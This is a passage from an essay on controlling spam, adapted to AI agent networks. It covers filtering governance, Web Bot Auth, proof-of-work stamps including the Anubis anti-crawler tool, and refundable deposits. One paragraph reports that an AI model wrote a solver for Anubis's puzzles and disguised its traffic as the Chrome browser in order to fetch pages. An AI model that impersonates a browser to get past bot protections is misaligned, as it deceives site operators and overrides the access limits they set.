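Gamba and colleagues argue that the methods that improved filtering also took away people's ability to challenge its decisions. When Spamhaus listed a server, its operator could read the criteria, dispute the listing in public, or persuade other operators to stop using the list. The learned filters that overtook the lists rely on data about many users' behaviour, which only the large providers hold. From the early 2010s, Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo handled so much of the world's mail that their decisions became the standard in practice. Coordination moved to M3AAWG, which restricts membership and doesn't publish its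 proceedings.

They call this process depoliticization, meaning that a question people could argue about becomes a technical setting they can't. In their account, outsiders can mount an organised challenge only if they can observe what is being judged, have their own infrastructure for applying a different judgement, and have a formal way to contest decisions. Blocklists met the first two conditions, because anyone could collect evidence of spam and any server could use the resulting list. Once good filtering needed private data, running one's own server was no longer enough.

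Google's FAQ offers to investigate delivery problems only for bulk senders that meet all its requirements. Senders can check their compliance on a dashboard, but Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* says the dashboard may omit data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect users' privacy. Small senders therefore get the least help, and they are also the least able to afford a specialist. A person running their own server may never learn why a correctly authenticated message went to spam.

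In other respects the account is too bleak. Google publishes its complaint limits, and its rejection codes identify the requirement a sender failed. M3AAWG publishes guidance even though its meetings are closed. Many mail servers still use Spamhaus. Gamba and colleagues' claim that the capacity to contest decisions "collapsed" is plausible, but nobody has measured it. They rely on earlier histories of email and don't count how many disputes senders won before and after the change.

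An open process also helps spammers, who can appeal too and can learn from published criteria what to avoid. Large providers can reasonably argue that explaining every decision would give spammers similar help.

The main alternative explanation for the concentration is that filtering works better at scale. Reiley and Rao say in their draft that economies of scale in spam prevention helped concentrate email in a few providers. On this view, users moved to Gmail partly because it had less spam, their spam reports improved its filter, and the better filter attracted more users. Small providers couldn't keep up however openly they governed themselves, and the loss of a public forum was a side effect of something most users wanted.

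Gamba and colleagues accept that central filtering improved inboxes, but they say that whether the improvement required the loss of organised challenge is "a causal question the cases do not settle". They argue that their cases do not support the idea that good performance requires central control. Their best example is uBlock Origin, an ad blocker that uses lists maintained by volunteers. It blocks far more advertising on Firefox than Google's built-in filter does in Chrome.

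But ads are easier to study than spam. Anyone can open a web page and see its ads, whereas email goes to private mailboxes, and volunteers see only what reaches their own mailboxes and decoys. The filters being compared also have different aims, since Chrome's is meant to remove only the most intrusive ads. The comparison shows that volunteers can maintain a good filter when the evidence is public, but the evidence for much spam no longer was.

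Good filtering probably needed data from many mailboxes, but one company didn't have to own them all. Volunteers had already built the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse, in which servers shared short fingerprints of the messages they received so that each could detect bulk mail. Spammers could weaken it by varying the text, and privacy law now restricts how services share data about senders. It is unknown whether a better-funded version could have matched Gmail's filtering.

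Agents may depend less on large providers than email users do. A language model can judge whether a message is relevant and honest without training on millions of other people's mail, so a recipient can have a good content filter without a large provider. But even a very good model can't tell from one message how many others the sender has written. Finding that out still takes information from other recipients, and whoever collects it could gain the position that Gmail has now.

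Gamba and colleagues see the same concentration beginning in the rules for agents. Their example is the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data. Anyone can propose changes to it and read the discussions, but a board of large member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the budget and membership of its parent foundation. User groups have no formal place. However, the foundation only began setting up its governance in December 2025, and Gamba and colleagues argue that its decisions are still open to challenge.

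### Signed identities for web agents

Web Bot Auth extends the idea behind DKIM to programs that visit websites. Sites have usually identified a bot by the name it gives or by its IP address. Anyone can copy a name, and an address can change or belong to a cloud company with thousands of customers. The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to produce a standard, and engineers from Cloudflare and Google wrote an early draft.

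In that design, the bot's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed path on its own domain. Each request from the bot includes the key's location and a signature that covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the key, usually keeps a copy for later visits, and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the site's name, a site that receives it can't reuse it to impersonate the bot at another site, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen signature will work. A2A messages usually travel over the same web protocol, so a recipient could ask agents that write to it for these signatures.

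This would give an agent like Tenner a way to identify itself. But the signature identifies the software's operator, who isn't always the person the agent acts for. If a million people use one company's agent, they may all share its key, and a site that blocks the key blocks all of them. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop can have a separate key, but no site will recognise it.

The standard is open, like DKIM. Operators need no permission to create a key, and any site can check one. The IETF also lets anyone join its discussions, unlike M3AAWG. Control is more likely to become concentrated through decisions about which keys to trust. Few site owners will want to assess thousands of unknown operators, and many already leave such decisions to the company that protects their site from attacks. Cloudflare protects roughly a fifth of all websites. It keeps a list of verified bots, which operators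 apply to join, and in July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. If most of the sites it protects keep its settings, an agent that Cloudflare rejects will lose access to a large part of the web.

Site owners have more say than Gmail's users. They can change Cloudflare's settings, let in a bot that it would block, or move to a competitor. In October 2025, Cloudflare also proposed a format for lists of known bots that anyone could publish and any site could follow. These would resemble the volunteer blocklists, but would name senders to recognise rather than refuse. Sites could choose between lists, and a bot operator rejected from one list could apply to another.

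However, a list of known bots is harder on newcomers than a blocklist. A new mail server in 2000 could reach most recipients until someone reported it, whereas a new agent would have to be listed before sites that rely on the list would let it in. The list's maintainers would also need a reason to include an agent like Tenner, whose key would have been less than a day old.

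## Proof-of-work stamps, from Hashcash to Anubis

An agent like Tenner has no track record, but proof of work would let it earn a stranger's attention by doing a calculation that is slow to perform and quick to check. The agent attaches the result to its message as a stamp. It needs no account, payment or approval to do this.

Researchers proposed such stamps for email in 1992, but the stamps never became common there. Since 2025, many websites have used the same idea against AI crawlers, so there is now evidence of how well it works when crawler operators try to defeat it.

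### A price paid in computation

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, begin with the 241 messages that one of them found after a short holiday. They didn't want to charge money for email, because a fee that deterred junk mail might also discourage friends and colleagues from writing. Instead, the sender's computer would evaluate a "pricing function" for each message. Such a function has three properties:

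- It is moderately hard to compute. In their example, the sender's computer needs ten seconds.
- It offers no saving in bulk. A thousand answers cost about a thousand times as much as one.
- It is easy to check. In the same example, the recipient needs a hundredth of a second.

Some puzzles that look suitable are ruled out because solving many of them together takes less work per puzzle. For example, finding which numbers in a fixed list add up to a given total is slow, but a spammer could prepare tables once and then solve each new case much faster.

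Their simplest pricing function uses square roots. Given a number *x* and a large prime *p*, the sender must find a number *y* whose square leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *p*. If *p* is 23 and *x* is 13, then *y* can be 6, because 36 is 23 + 13. The recipient can check the answer with one multiplication, but the sender needs about a thousand to find it when *p* is 1,024 bits long.

The sender gets *x* by running the message, the time and the recipient's address through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, random-looking number. Changing one character of the text changes the whole number, so each answer works for only one message to one recipient. The recipient's mail program discards any message with a wrong answer or an old timestamp.

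This would also have made it impractical to send bulk mail that people wanted, such as a call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore preferred functions with a shortcut, a secret that makes the answer easy to compute. One of their designs adapts a digital signature scheme. Whoever holds the secret key can sign at once, while everyone else must forge a signature by trial and error, which takes about 2^*k* attempts. They suggest setting *k* to 10, which means about a thousand attempts.

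A "pricing authority", which everyone would have to obey, would choose the function, set the fees and share the secret with trusted agents, who would stamp approved bulk mail for money. The authority would decide which bulk senders got a discount, but it couldn't silence ordinary senders, who could always do the slow calculation.

Dwork and Naor also let each recipient keep a list of frequent correspondents who need no stamp. A person joining a mailing list would add its address to their exemption list. No authority is needed, since each recipient controls their own exemptions.

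### How Hashcash works

Adam Back proposed Hashcash in 1997 without knowing of the earlier work. Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash* that the sender looks for a text whose hash begins with a certain number of zero bits. The fastest known method is to keep trying different texts. In the later version 1 format, the text has seven fields, shown here with invented values.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
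|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | Identifies the format |
| Bits | 20 | States how many zero bits the sender claims |
| Date | 261205 | Lets the recipient reject old stamps |
| Resource | quotes@plumber.example | Ties the stamp to one recipient |
| Extension | (empty) | Leaves room for extra data |
| Random text | Xk3v9QeLr2 | Keeps two senders from making the same stamp |
| Counter | 8fA2 | Changes with every attempt |

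Making and using a stamp takes five steps:

1. The sender fills in every field and gives the counter a starting value.
2. It hashes the whole text.
3. If the hash doesn't begin with 20 zero bits, it changes the counter and tries again.
4. When it succeeds, it sends the stamp in the message's header.
5. The recipient hashes the stamp once and checks the zeros, the address and the date. It also checks that the stamp isn't in its database of spent stamps, then adds it. Expired stamps can be deleted.

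Each bit of a hash is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attempt has a 1 in 2^*k* chance of producing *k* zero bits, and the sender needs 2^*k* attempts on average. For 20 bits that is 1,048,576 attempts, and each further bit doubles the number. About one stamp in twenty takes more than three times the average. The recipient needs only one hash to check a stamp, however many zero bits it requires.

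Hashcash has no secret shortcut for making stamps, so it needs no authority to guard one. The hash function is public, each recipient can choose how many bits to demand, and anyone can check a stamp. The sender picks its own random text, so it doesn't have to ask the recipient for a puzzle first. This suits email, where a message may pass through several servers before it arrives. But senders of wanted bulk mail must do the full computation for every stamp unless recipients exempt them.

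An attacker could spend a year making stamps that all carry the same future date, then use them together to overwhelm a recipient. To prevent this, Back suggests that stamps include a public value that nobody can predict, such as the week's winning lottery numbers. Where two computers are in direct contact, the recipient can instead issue a fresh puzzle to each sender and make the puzzles harder when it is busy. An A2A agent could state on its agent card how many bits a stamp needs, or answer a first request with a puzzle.

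Hashcash was hard to introduce gradually because a recipient who required stamps would have lost mail from nearly everyone, and a sender who attached them gained little. The spam filter SpamAssassin did count a valid stamp in a message's favour. The messaging network Nostr later adopted a similar scheme.

### How much work would stop a spammer

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) assumed that every email except mailing-list traffic needed a stamp. They calculated how long each stamp would have to take to compute, both for spammers who buy their computers and for those who steal them.

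A suitable computer cost $500 and lasted about 1,000 days, or 50 cents a day. Electricity added 25 cents and the internet connection at most another 25, for a total of up to $1 a day. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, so each machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to cover its costs. A stamp that took 4.3 seconds to compute would limit each machine to that number.

But if stamps made spam scarcer, spammers could raise their prices. They had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford this again. If 0.003% of recipients bought something, the advertiser would pay $33 for each sale, while a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a machine sending 2,000 emails a day earns $2, or $1 after costs. A spammer with 100 machines would then make $100 a day, which Laurie and Clayton took to be the least a serious spammer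 would work for. Limiting each machine to 2,000 emails a day requires a stamp that takes 43 seconds to compute.

A spammer willing to accept a smaller profit would continue. Removing the profit entirely would require a limit of 1,000 emails a day, with each stamp taking 86 seconds to compute. But Laurie and Clayton may have assumed far too high a response rate. Kanich and colleagues later measured one sale per 12 million addresses in the Storm campaign, a rate about 370 times lower. At 2004 costs, a 0.7-second stamp would have made that campaign unprofitable if its operators had used their own computers.

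Storm ran on hijacked computers, so the spammer didn't pay for the computing that stamps require. The only limit is how many stamps the machines can make. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines, which was plausible because one security firm thought a single virus had infected that many in January 2004. A machine that made stamps in the background could stay infected for a long time, because its owner wouldn't notice. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam to 1% of that would mean limiting each hijacked machine to 250 emails a day, so each stamp would have to take 346 seconds to make.

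Honest users would have to live within the same limits. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers steal a million |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per stamp | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Allowance divided by average honest use | 33 | 4 |
| The same, if spammers' machines are four times as fast | 8 | not applicable |

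The speed adjustment applies only to bought machines, because spammers would buy fast ones, while stolen machines vary in speed. Laurie and Clayton had wanted a margin of many thousands, rather than 4 or 8.

Some people also send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton counted a weekday's email from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, excluding infected or misconfigured machines. Of the senders, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 emails, but 1.56% sent more than four times that and 0.62% more than eight times. Some of these may have been running mailing lists, but others were probably businesses that could not have stamped all their mail. The hourly figures were worse, because spammers can run their machines all night while many people switch theirs on just before they write. Depending on the limit, stamps would have delayed 5% or 13% of users.

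The calculation for stolen machines can be turned into a formula for other networks:

seconds per stamp = 86,400 × stolen machines ÷ (genuine messages per day × acceptable ratio of spam to genuine messages)

Proof-of-work stamps look unpromising for a new agent network, because it has little genuine traffic. Suppose agents exchange 25 million genuine messages a day, a thousandth as many as email carried in 2004. If each stamp took 43 seconds to compute, 12,500 stolen computers could send that many spam messages. A botnet of a million computers could do so even if each stamp took almost an hour.

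### Sparing honest senders

Back replied by proposing to require stamps only for introductions. Once the recipient has accepted a sender, later messages need no stamp, just as Dwork and Naor exempted frequent correspondents. If two of a person's 60 daily emails go to strangers, that person needs only two 346-second stamps, which take less than 12 minutes in total, and the margin rises from 4 to 125.

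Laurie and Clayton recognised that exemptions could spare honest senders but expected such schemes to be complex and fragile. In 2004 a spammer could often forge an exempt address, and even with today's authentication, an infected computer can send messages to its owner's contacts. Requiring stamps only for introductions also gives the least help to agents that mainly contact strangers. An agent asking a hundred unfamiliar plumbers for quotes would need a hundred stamps, which would take a single computer 72 minutes at 43 seconds each, or nearly ten hours at 346 seconds each.

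In *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006), Liu and Camp proposed giving easy puzzles to senders with a good reputation and hard puzzles to those with a bad one. They modelled the reputation scores on systems that anti-spam companies were already using, and argued that this would work even against spammers with stolen computers. Their scheme answers Laurie and Clayton's main objection, which depends on everyone facing the same puzzle. If honest senders need one second per stamp, they can send 1,440 times the average amount of email, however hard the puzzles are for spammers.

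The scores would have to change quickly. Some Storm machines escaped the blocklist for at least an hour and a half, long enough to send 5,400 messages with one-second stamps. A spammer with a bad record could also return under a new key, so stamps for newcomers must require enough computation to deter spam by themselves. Whoever keeps the scores decides which senders have to do that much computation.

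Laurie and Clayton note that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast PC could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. Memory-bound puzzles narrow this gap because memory speeds vary much less than processor speeds. They make the computer look up unpredictable entries in a table too large for the processor's cache, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. In 2003 Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg designed memory-bound puzzles that took the slowest machines only about four times as long as the fastest.

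Laurie and Clayton's margin of 8 already assumes memory-bound puzzles this good. With an ordinary puzzle that took a spammer's PC 43 seconds, a Palm Pilot could have sent only about six emails a day. But memory-bound puzzles do little to stop spammers who use stolen computers, because those computers have memory too.

### Stamps for visiting websites

The developer Xe Iaso created Anubis in January 2025, after an Amazon crawler overloaded a server Iaso ran. Anubis is free software that sits in front of a website and requests proof of work from visitors. Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Now Cost More CPU Than All Your Real Traffic Combined* (2026) lists the Linux kernel, the desktop project GNOME and the video software FFmpeg among its users. The OAPEN Library of open-access academic books also uses Anubis.

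Anubis sends the visitor's browser a puzzle and a small program to solve it. The browser looks for a number that, when appended to the puzzle's text, gives a hash beginning with four zeros at the default difficulty of 4. Each zero is a hexadecimal digit, worth four bits, so finding 16 zero bits takes 65,536 attempts on average. Each further level takes 16 times as much work. Once the browser solves the puzzle, the site gives it a cookie that normally admits it for a week. This is Back's version for computers in direct contact, except that one stamp covers many visits.

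Leaf, a hobby site with statistics for the video game Halo Infinite, installed Anubis after its traffic rose from 50,000 to over 4 million requests a day. The operator's *Anubis* (Ramblings of a Tampa engineer, 2026) reports that in the first six hours, the software challenged roughly 468,000 requests, of which only 1,479 (0.3%) led to a solved puzzle. The puzzles took 367 milliseconds on average, and the server's load fell from more than it could handle to almost nothing.

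A third of a second of computing is too little to deter a crawler that can do it. Most of the bots probably failed because they couldn't run the program at all. If so, Leaf shows that an unfamiliar obstacle can stop bots, but gives little evidence of how they respond to having to spend computing time.

Anubis's rules at Leaf also let in 60,000 requests from Google's search crawler without a puzzle. Smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo had exemptions too, but a new search engine would have to solve the puzzles or persuade someone to add it to the rules. The exemptions therefore give some power to whoever writes the default settings, even though the puzzle itself needs no authority.

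Other operators also reported large reductions. According to Pinggy, GNOME said about 3.2% of requests to its code-hosting site passed the puzzle. In a reply to *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a user from the Finnish platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi said traffic had fallen by 60–70%, with no reports of blocked visitors. However, people who can't open a page may leave without telling anyone.

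### What critics calculated

In *Anubis* (August 2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated how much computing a crawler would need to get past Anubis's puzzles. Ormandy assumed 11,508 protected sites, the number of people who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Google's smallest free cloud machine could compute about two million hashes a second, enough to get a week's access to all of those sites in six minutes. Ormandy also found that Anubis accepted the same solved puzzle twice, the kind of reuse that Hashcash's database of spent stamps is meant to prevent. The maintainer fixed this within minutes of hearing about it.

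Anubis delays people more than bots because a browser runs the puzzle much more slowly than a purpose-built program does. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimates that the default puzzle takes 130 milliseconds of computing in a browser and 1.3 milliseconds in such a program. With loading time, a person may wait one to five seconds. If people solve ten million puzzles a day and wait two seconds for each, they lose about 230 years every year. Anubis also shuts out text browsers and other software that can't run the puzzle.

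Zakaria ran into Anubis after asking an AI model to read a Linux mailing list as background for some programming. The model wrote a program that solves Anubis's puzzles and imitates the Chrome browser's connections. Zakaria wanted only a few pages for a legitimate purpose, but the easiest way to get them was to make the software pass for a person's browser, which is much like what Tenner complained about.

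A programmer who posts on Hacker News as semiquaver had a similar experience with an iPhone. A site had set Anubis to difficulty 6, and the phone's browser needed about three minutes to solve the puzzle. With ten minutes of help from AI, semiquaver built a solver that could try 200 million hashes a second, about 2,000 times as many as the browser. At that speed, the same puzzle takes less than a tenth of a second.

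### When crawlers began to solve the puzzles

The code host Codeberg reported in August 2025 that crawlers had learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. A year later, kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, had the same problem. Its administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had evidence that bots were solving puzzles at difficulty 5, which takes about a million attempts. He wrote that raising the difficulty to 6 would make the site usable "only to extremely patient people".

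The site receives about six million requests a day for pages showing individual changes to the code. Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that Anubis stops about two-thirds of them. In another post that August, Ryabitsev said that Anubis and some other checks together removed about 45% of all requests. The two figures may cover different periods or different kinds of page, but by either one, millions of requests get through every day. Serving crawlers takes 14 to 16 of kernel.org's 90 processor cores, more than all legitimate use.

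Many crawlers now go through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that relay someone else's traffic. Some of these proxies run on infected computers or televisions. Ryabitsev found in the site's logs that each address makes only a few requests and then disappears, so blocking it achieves little. He didn't know whether the home devices solved the puzzles or passed them to a central server. If a server solves them, crawlers are using other people's devices for their addresses rather than their computing power. This differs from the attack Laurie and Clayton feared, but it defeats the site's other defences just as well.

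A central server could compute the crawlers' stamps with only a few processor cores. Suppose crawlers change address so often that they need a new stamp every four pages, instead of reusing a cookie for a week as Ormandy's estimate assumed. To get two million requests a day through, they would need 500,000 stamps. At difficulty 5 and the speed Ormandy measured, computing those stamps would take about three cores working full-time. The requests would keep at least 14 of kernel.org's cores busy.

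Some people who replied to semiquaver defend Anubis by saying that it only has to stop careless bots from overloading a site. They add that solving the puzzle starts a session, which the site can limit. A crawler that requests too many pages loses its session and has to start again with a new stamp and a new address. This is a better use of stamps than requiring one for every page, because only abusive visitors have to keep solving puzzles. It works only if the site can recognise abuse within a few requests.

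Iaso is also working on a shared database of reputations, which could bring Anubis closer to Liu and Camp's scheme. Another planned change replaces the ordinary hash with argon2id, a function that needs a lot of memory for each attempt. Iaso expects this to defeat solvers that run on graphics chips (*It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*). Browsers with WebAssembly switched off will get a slower version, because Iaso didn't want to lock people out, as the earlier post *I hate compilers* explains.

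Kernel.org is considering offering fewer pages for crawlers to request and restricting anonymous visitors' access to the pages that put the most load on its servers. The code would remain public, and anyone could still download it in bulk.

### What a stamp would cost an agent

An agent can run a fast solver instead of a browser, and it can often wait several minutes for a stamp, longer than most people would wait for a web page. Recipients could therefore require much more work than Anubis does.

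Suppose a processor core costs 3.6 cents an hour to rent, or a thousandth of a cent per second. This round figure is illustrative, but close to Laurie and Clayton's dollar a day for a whole computer. At Ormandy's measured speed, stamps for 100,000 messages would cost the following:

| Stamp | Computing time per message | Cost for 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, Anubis's default | 0.03 seconds | $0.03 |
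| 20 bits | 0.5 seconds | $0.50 |
| Laurie and Clayton's stamp for bought computers | 43 seconds | $43 |
| Laurie and Clayton's stamp for stolen computers | 346 seconds | $346 |

At the model prices assumed earlier, writing 100,000 individual messages costs $350, and reading them costs the recipients $250. A 20-bit stamp would add about a seventh of 1% to the cost of writing each message, which no sender would notice. For a spammer who sends the same template 100,000 times, stamps would raise the bill from a quarter of a cent to 50 cents, but recipients would still spend about 500 times as much as the sender. For a stamp to cost the sender as much as reading the message costs the recipient, it would need about 250 seconds of computing, or roughly 29 zero bits.

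However, the same 29-bit stamp would take an hour and a half in semiquaver's phone browser and under three seconds with the fast solver on the same phone. Special hardware could widen the gap much further. semiquaver mentions a $5,000 Bitcoin miner that computes 200 trillion hashes a second. Such miners accept only Bitcoin's data format, so they can't make these stamps, but a chip designed for stamps might be as fast. At the same price and speed, a chip that lasted 1,000 days and used 3.5 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $13.40 a day and make about 24 million stamps for a cent. Nobody would design one while stamps were rare, but spammers would have a reason to if most agents demanded them.

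A network of agents would therefore need a puzzle like argon2id, which limits the advantage of specialized chips. Checking a stamp would then take longer, perhaps a twentieth of a second, and attackers could send false stamps to waste the recipient's time. But the check would still cost about 5,000 times less than having a model read the message.

Stolen computers would remain a problem. If each stamp took 250 seconds to compute, a thousand stolen computers could send 346,000 messages a day, which would cost recipients $864 to read. Without any limit, the same computers could send tens of millions.

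The agent looking for a plumber would need about seven hours on one core to stamp a hundred requests. It could rent a hundred cores and finish in about four minutes for the same 25 cents, but its owner would then be paying postage in money, and that money would go to a cloud company rather than to the plumbers who pay to read the requests.

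## Paid postage and refundable deposits

If senders paid the recipient instead of a cloud company, the money could cover the cost of reading, and a recipient who liked the message could refund the payment. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash worked out the economics of this kind of refundable deposit, which they call an attention bond, in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006).

### How an attention bond works

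1. The recipient announces the deposit it wants from strangers.
2. A stranger attaches at least that much to its first message. The recipient's software deletes first messages that arrive without it.
3. The recipient reads the message, then keeps or returns the deposit as it likes.
4. If it wants to hear more, it adds the sender to an allowlist, and later messages need no deposit.

The sender loses money only when the recipient keeps the deposit. As before, let *v* be the sender's expected gain from a message and *s* the cost of sending it. If *d* is the deposit and *p* is the chance of losing it, the sender writes when

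*v* > *s* + *p* × *d*

Suppose every agent asks for a ten-cent deposit. An agent that wants quotes from a hundred plumbers has to put up $10. If five of the plumbers keep the money, it loses 50 cents, or half a cent per request, which is cheap for a few good quotes. A bulk sender writing to 100,000 agents has to put up $10,000. If 95% of them keep the deposit, each message costs an average of 9.5 cents. A sender who earns $20 per sale would then need one sale per 210 recipients to break even, while Storm's pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12 million addresses.

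Ordinary postage of 9.5 cents would deter the bulk sender just as well, but the plumber requests would cost $9.50 instead of 50 cents. A deposit can suit both senders because the recipient reads the message before deciding how much the sender pays.

A deposit is less of a deterrent to senders with a lot to gain. If one agent in 10,000 can be tricked into paying out $2,000, each message is worth 20 cents to the attacker, twice the 10-cent deposit. Lim (2008) argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that spammers could send from hijacked machines, which also undermine proof-of-work stamps.

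There is little direct evidence of how people respond to such charges. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which Kraut and colleagues charged senders postage for email. Senders wrote fewer messages and chose their recipients more carefully, but recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign that a message was valuable.

### Can a deposit beat a perfect filter?

Loder and colleagues argue that the attention bond can sometimes serve the recipient better than an imaginary filter that costs nothing, makes no mistakes and removes every message the recipient would rather not read. Suppose reading a message would cost the recipient two cents more than it is worth to them, but the sender would gain ten cents. The filter would block the message, but if it were delivered and the sender paid the recipient five cents, both would be better off.

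In the basic version of their model, recipients keep every deposit. The model assumes that values are spread evenly over a range and that a message's value to the sender is unrelated to its value to the recipient. Let *G* be the most any sender can gain from a message, and *m* the average value of a message to the recipient after subtracting the cost of reading it. If most messages are unwelcome, *m* is negative. The deposit that earns the recipient the most is (*G* − *m*) / 2.

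For example, suppose the value of a message to its recipient ranges from a loss of ten cents to a gain of two cents. One in six messages is welcome, and the average message costs the recipient four cents. The table compares two groups of senders, assuming sending is free.

| For every 100 messages people might send | Senders gain up to 20 cents | Senders gain up to 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Best deposit | 12 cents | none works |
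| Messages sent with that deposit | 40 | 0 |
| Recipient's gain with the deposit | $3.20 | $0 |
| Recipient's gain with a perfect filter | $0.17 | $0.17 |

In the first case the bond is clearly better for the recipient, who collects $4.80 and loses only $1.60 on reading. In the second case the recipient would need more than four cents a message to come out ahead, but no sender will pay more than two. The filter still lets through the roughly 17 welcome messages.

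The condition in the paper's Proposition 1 is wrong in the second case. It squares the best deposit, which the formula puts at three cents, and so implies that the bond beats a perfect filter, even though nobody would pay three cents. The equation in the proof uses (*G* + *m*) / 2 instead of the deposit, and even that works only when the largest possible gain exceeds the recipient's average loss. The bond can therefore beat a perfect filter, but in fewer cases than the proposition states.

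Returning some deposits would help in the second case. If senders knew which messages were welcome and could count on a refund for them, they would send only those, and the recipient would be as well off as with the filter. But strangers often don't know what a recipient wants, and the recipient has to be willing to give the money back.

Payment suits agents better than people in one respect, because the cost of an agent reading a message is mostly the model provider's bill, which a payment can cover exactly. A few cents may not make up for interrupting a person's work. Covering the bill would not adequately compensate for a message that hijacks the agent, however.

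### The temptation to keep the money

A recipient that cares only about its own income will ask for too large a deposit. In the first example, the best deposit for senders and recipients combined would be four cents, the average harm to the recipient. Their total gain would then be $6.40 per hundred possible messages, compared with $4.80 when the recipient asks for 12 cents. Recipients may also charge useful senders more than useless ones if the useful ones have more to gain from getting through.

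Loder and colleagues give four reasons why a recipient might still return a deposit:

- A refund shows the sender that the recipient is interested, which can start a profitable relationship.
- A reputation for giving refunds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford the risk.
- Senders with limited time or money will choose recipients who cost them less.
- Two parties who expect to write to each other often can save themselves the trouble of repeatedly claiming deposits.

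These reasons are convincing for the plumbers. A plumber who might earn $200 from a job has no reason to annoy the customer over ten cents, and customers can go elsewhere. The reasons are weaker for someone like Jeff Sebo, because many iLands agents wanted to reach him and another recipient cannot easily replace him. Reputation works only if senders can see how often a recipient gives refunds, so somebody has to record the refunds and stop recipients from faking the record.

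Another solution is to give forfeited deposits to a charity. The recipient then has no financial reason to lie about whether a message was welcome, but is not paid for reading it. Bonded Sender, a commercial programme for bulk email, worked this way.

### Bonded Sender

IronPort, which made email equipment, often had to find out why internet providers were blocking its customers' mail. Its solution was a list of senders who had put up money as a bond for good behaviour. Before the launch, eWeek's *Pre-Approval for Mass E-Mailers on Tap* reported that recipients of unwanted mail would be able to charge a small fee against the sender's bond.

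By May 2004, Microsoft had been using the list for five months at Hotmail and MSN. According to Microsoft (2004), the privacy organisation TRUSTe certified the senders, monitored complaints and handled disputes. The receiving server looked up the sender's IP address through DNS, as it would with a blocklist, but a match let the mail skip the spam filter.

According to *How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004), a company sending five million emails a month paid $750 to apply to Bonded Sender and $2,000 a year for a licence, and posted a $1,000 bond. The largest senders paid $10,000 a year and posted a bond of at least $4,000. Above a threshold of one complaint per million messages, each complaint cost the sender $20 of its bond, which IronPort gave to the Internet Education Foundation.

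Taken literally, this was strict. A sender of five million emails a month could have received five complaints without charge, and another 50 would have used up its bond. Google's current target of 0.1% would allow the same sender 5,000 complaints. IronPort told Roberts that it weighted complaints to account for mistaken ones, so the real limit may have been looser.

Bonded Sender was little use to senders whom recipients didn't know. Applicants needed a record of good sending, and recipients had to have opted in, although the programme counted a pre-ticked box as consent. A larger bond couldn't make up for a missing opt-in. The bond therefore discouraged established marketers from misbehaving, but the programme didn't test whether deposits could make unsolicited mail worth reading.

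IronPort also had trouble attracting both senders and mail providers. According to Tech Monitor, IronPort's chief executive, Scott Weiss, said that senders didn't want to pay until providers used the list, while providers saw little value in an almost empty list. Microsoft joined without paying or being paid, and Weiss said the programme was meant only to break even. Around the time Microsoft joined, the programme had about 50 senders, including Amazon, and covered perhaps a quarter of the world's mailboxes.

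The email company Return Path later bought the programme, and its executives told Adweek that it covered about 35% of inboxes. *Update Bonded Sender tests*, a request to the makers of the spam filter SpamAssassin, shows that the programme had become Sender Score Certified by October 2007. At that time, SpamAssassin took up to 4.3 points off the spam score of listed senders. Scheidell (2008), in *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, complained that mail given this reduction was more likely to be unwanted than not. That was one administrator's experience, but it shows why a recipient might not want someone else to decide when a bond exempts a message from filtering.

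### Goodmail and the campaign against an "email tax"

Goodmail Systems instead charged for each message through a service called CertifiedEmail. Approved senders attached an encrypted token to their mail, and the provider checked the token and displayed the message with a blue ribbon. Goodmail described the service as a way to prove that a message was authentic and its sender legitimate.

In 2006, AOL and Yahoo announced plans to use CertifiedEmail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2006), a digital-rights group, put the price at a quarter of a cent per message. It objected that paying senders would bypass the providers' filters, and it expected the providers to treat more unpaid mail as spam. At that price, a sender of five million emails a month would have paid $150,000 a year, 75 times Bonded Sender's licence fee.

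On 28 February 2006, more than 50 groups launched a campaign called DearAOL. Free Press' *Diverse Coalition Teams Up to Fight AOL's 'Email Tax'* (2006) lists among them the campaigning group MoveOn, Gun Owners of America, the Humane Society and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. The coalition later grew to over 500 organisations, and its petitions drew more than 300,000 signatures, by EFF's count.

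In April, AOL began rejecting emails that mentioned the campaign's website. More than a hundred people who had signed the petition tried emailing friends at AOL, and their messages bounced. AOL fixed this quickly once it became public, and the block could have been an accident. Danny O'Brien of EFF said that internet providers often blocked legitimate mail for flimsy reasons, and that CertifiedEmail would let AOL profit by charging senders to avoid its faulty filters.

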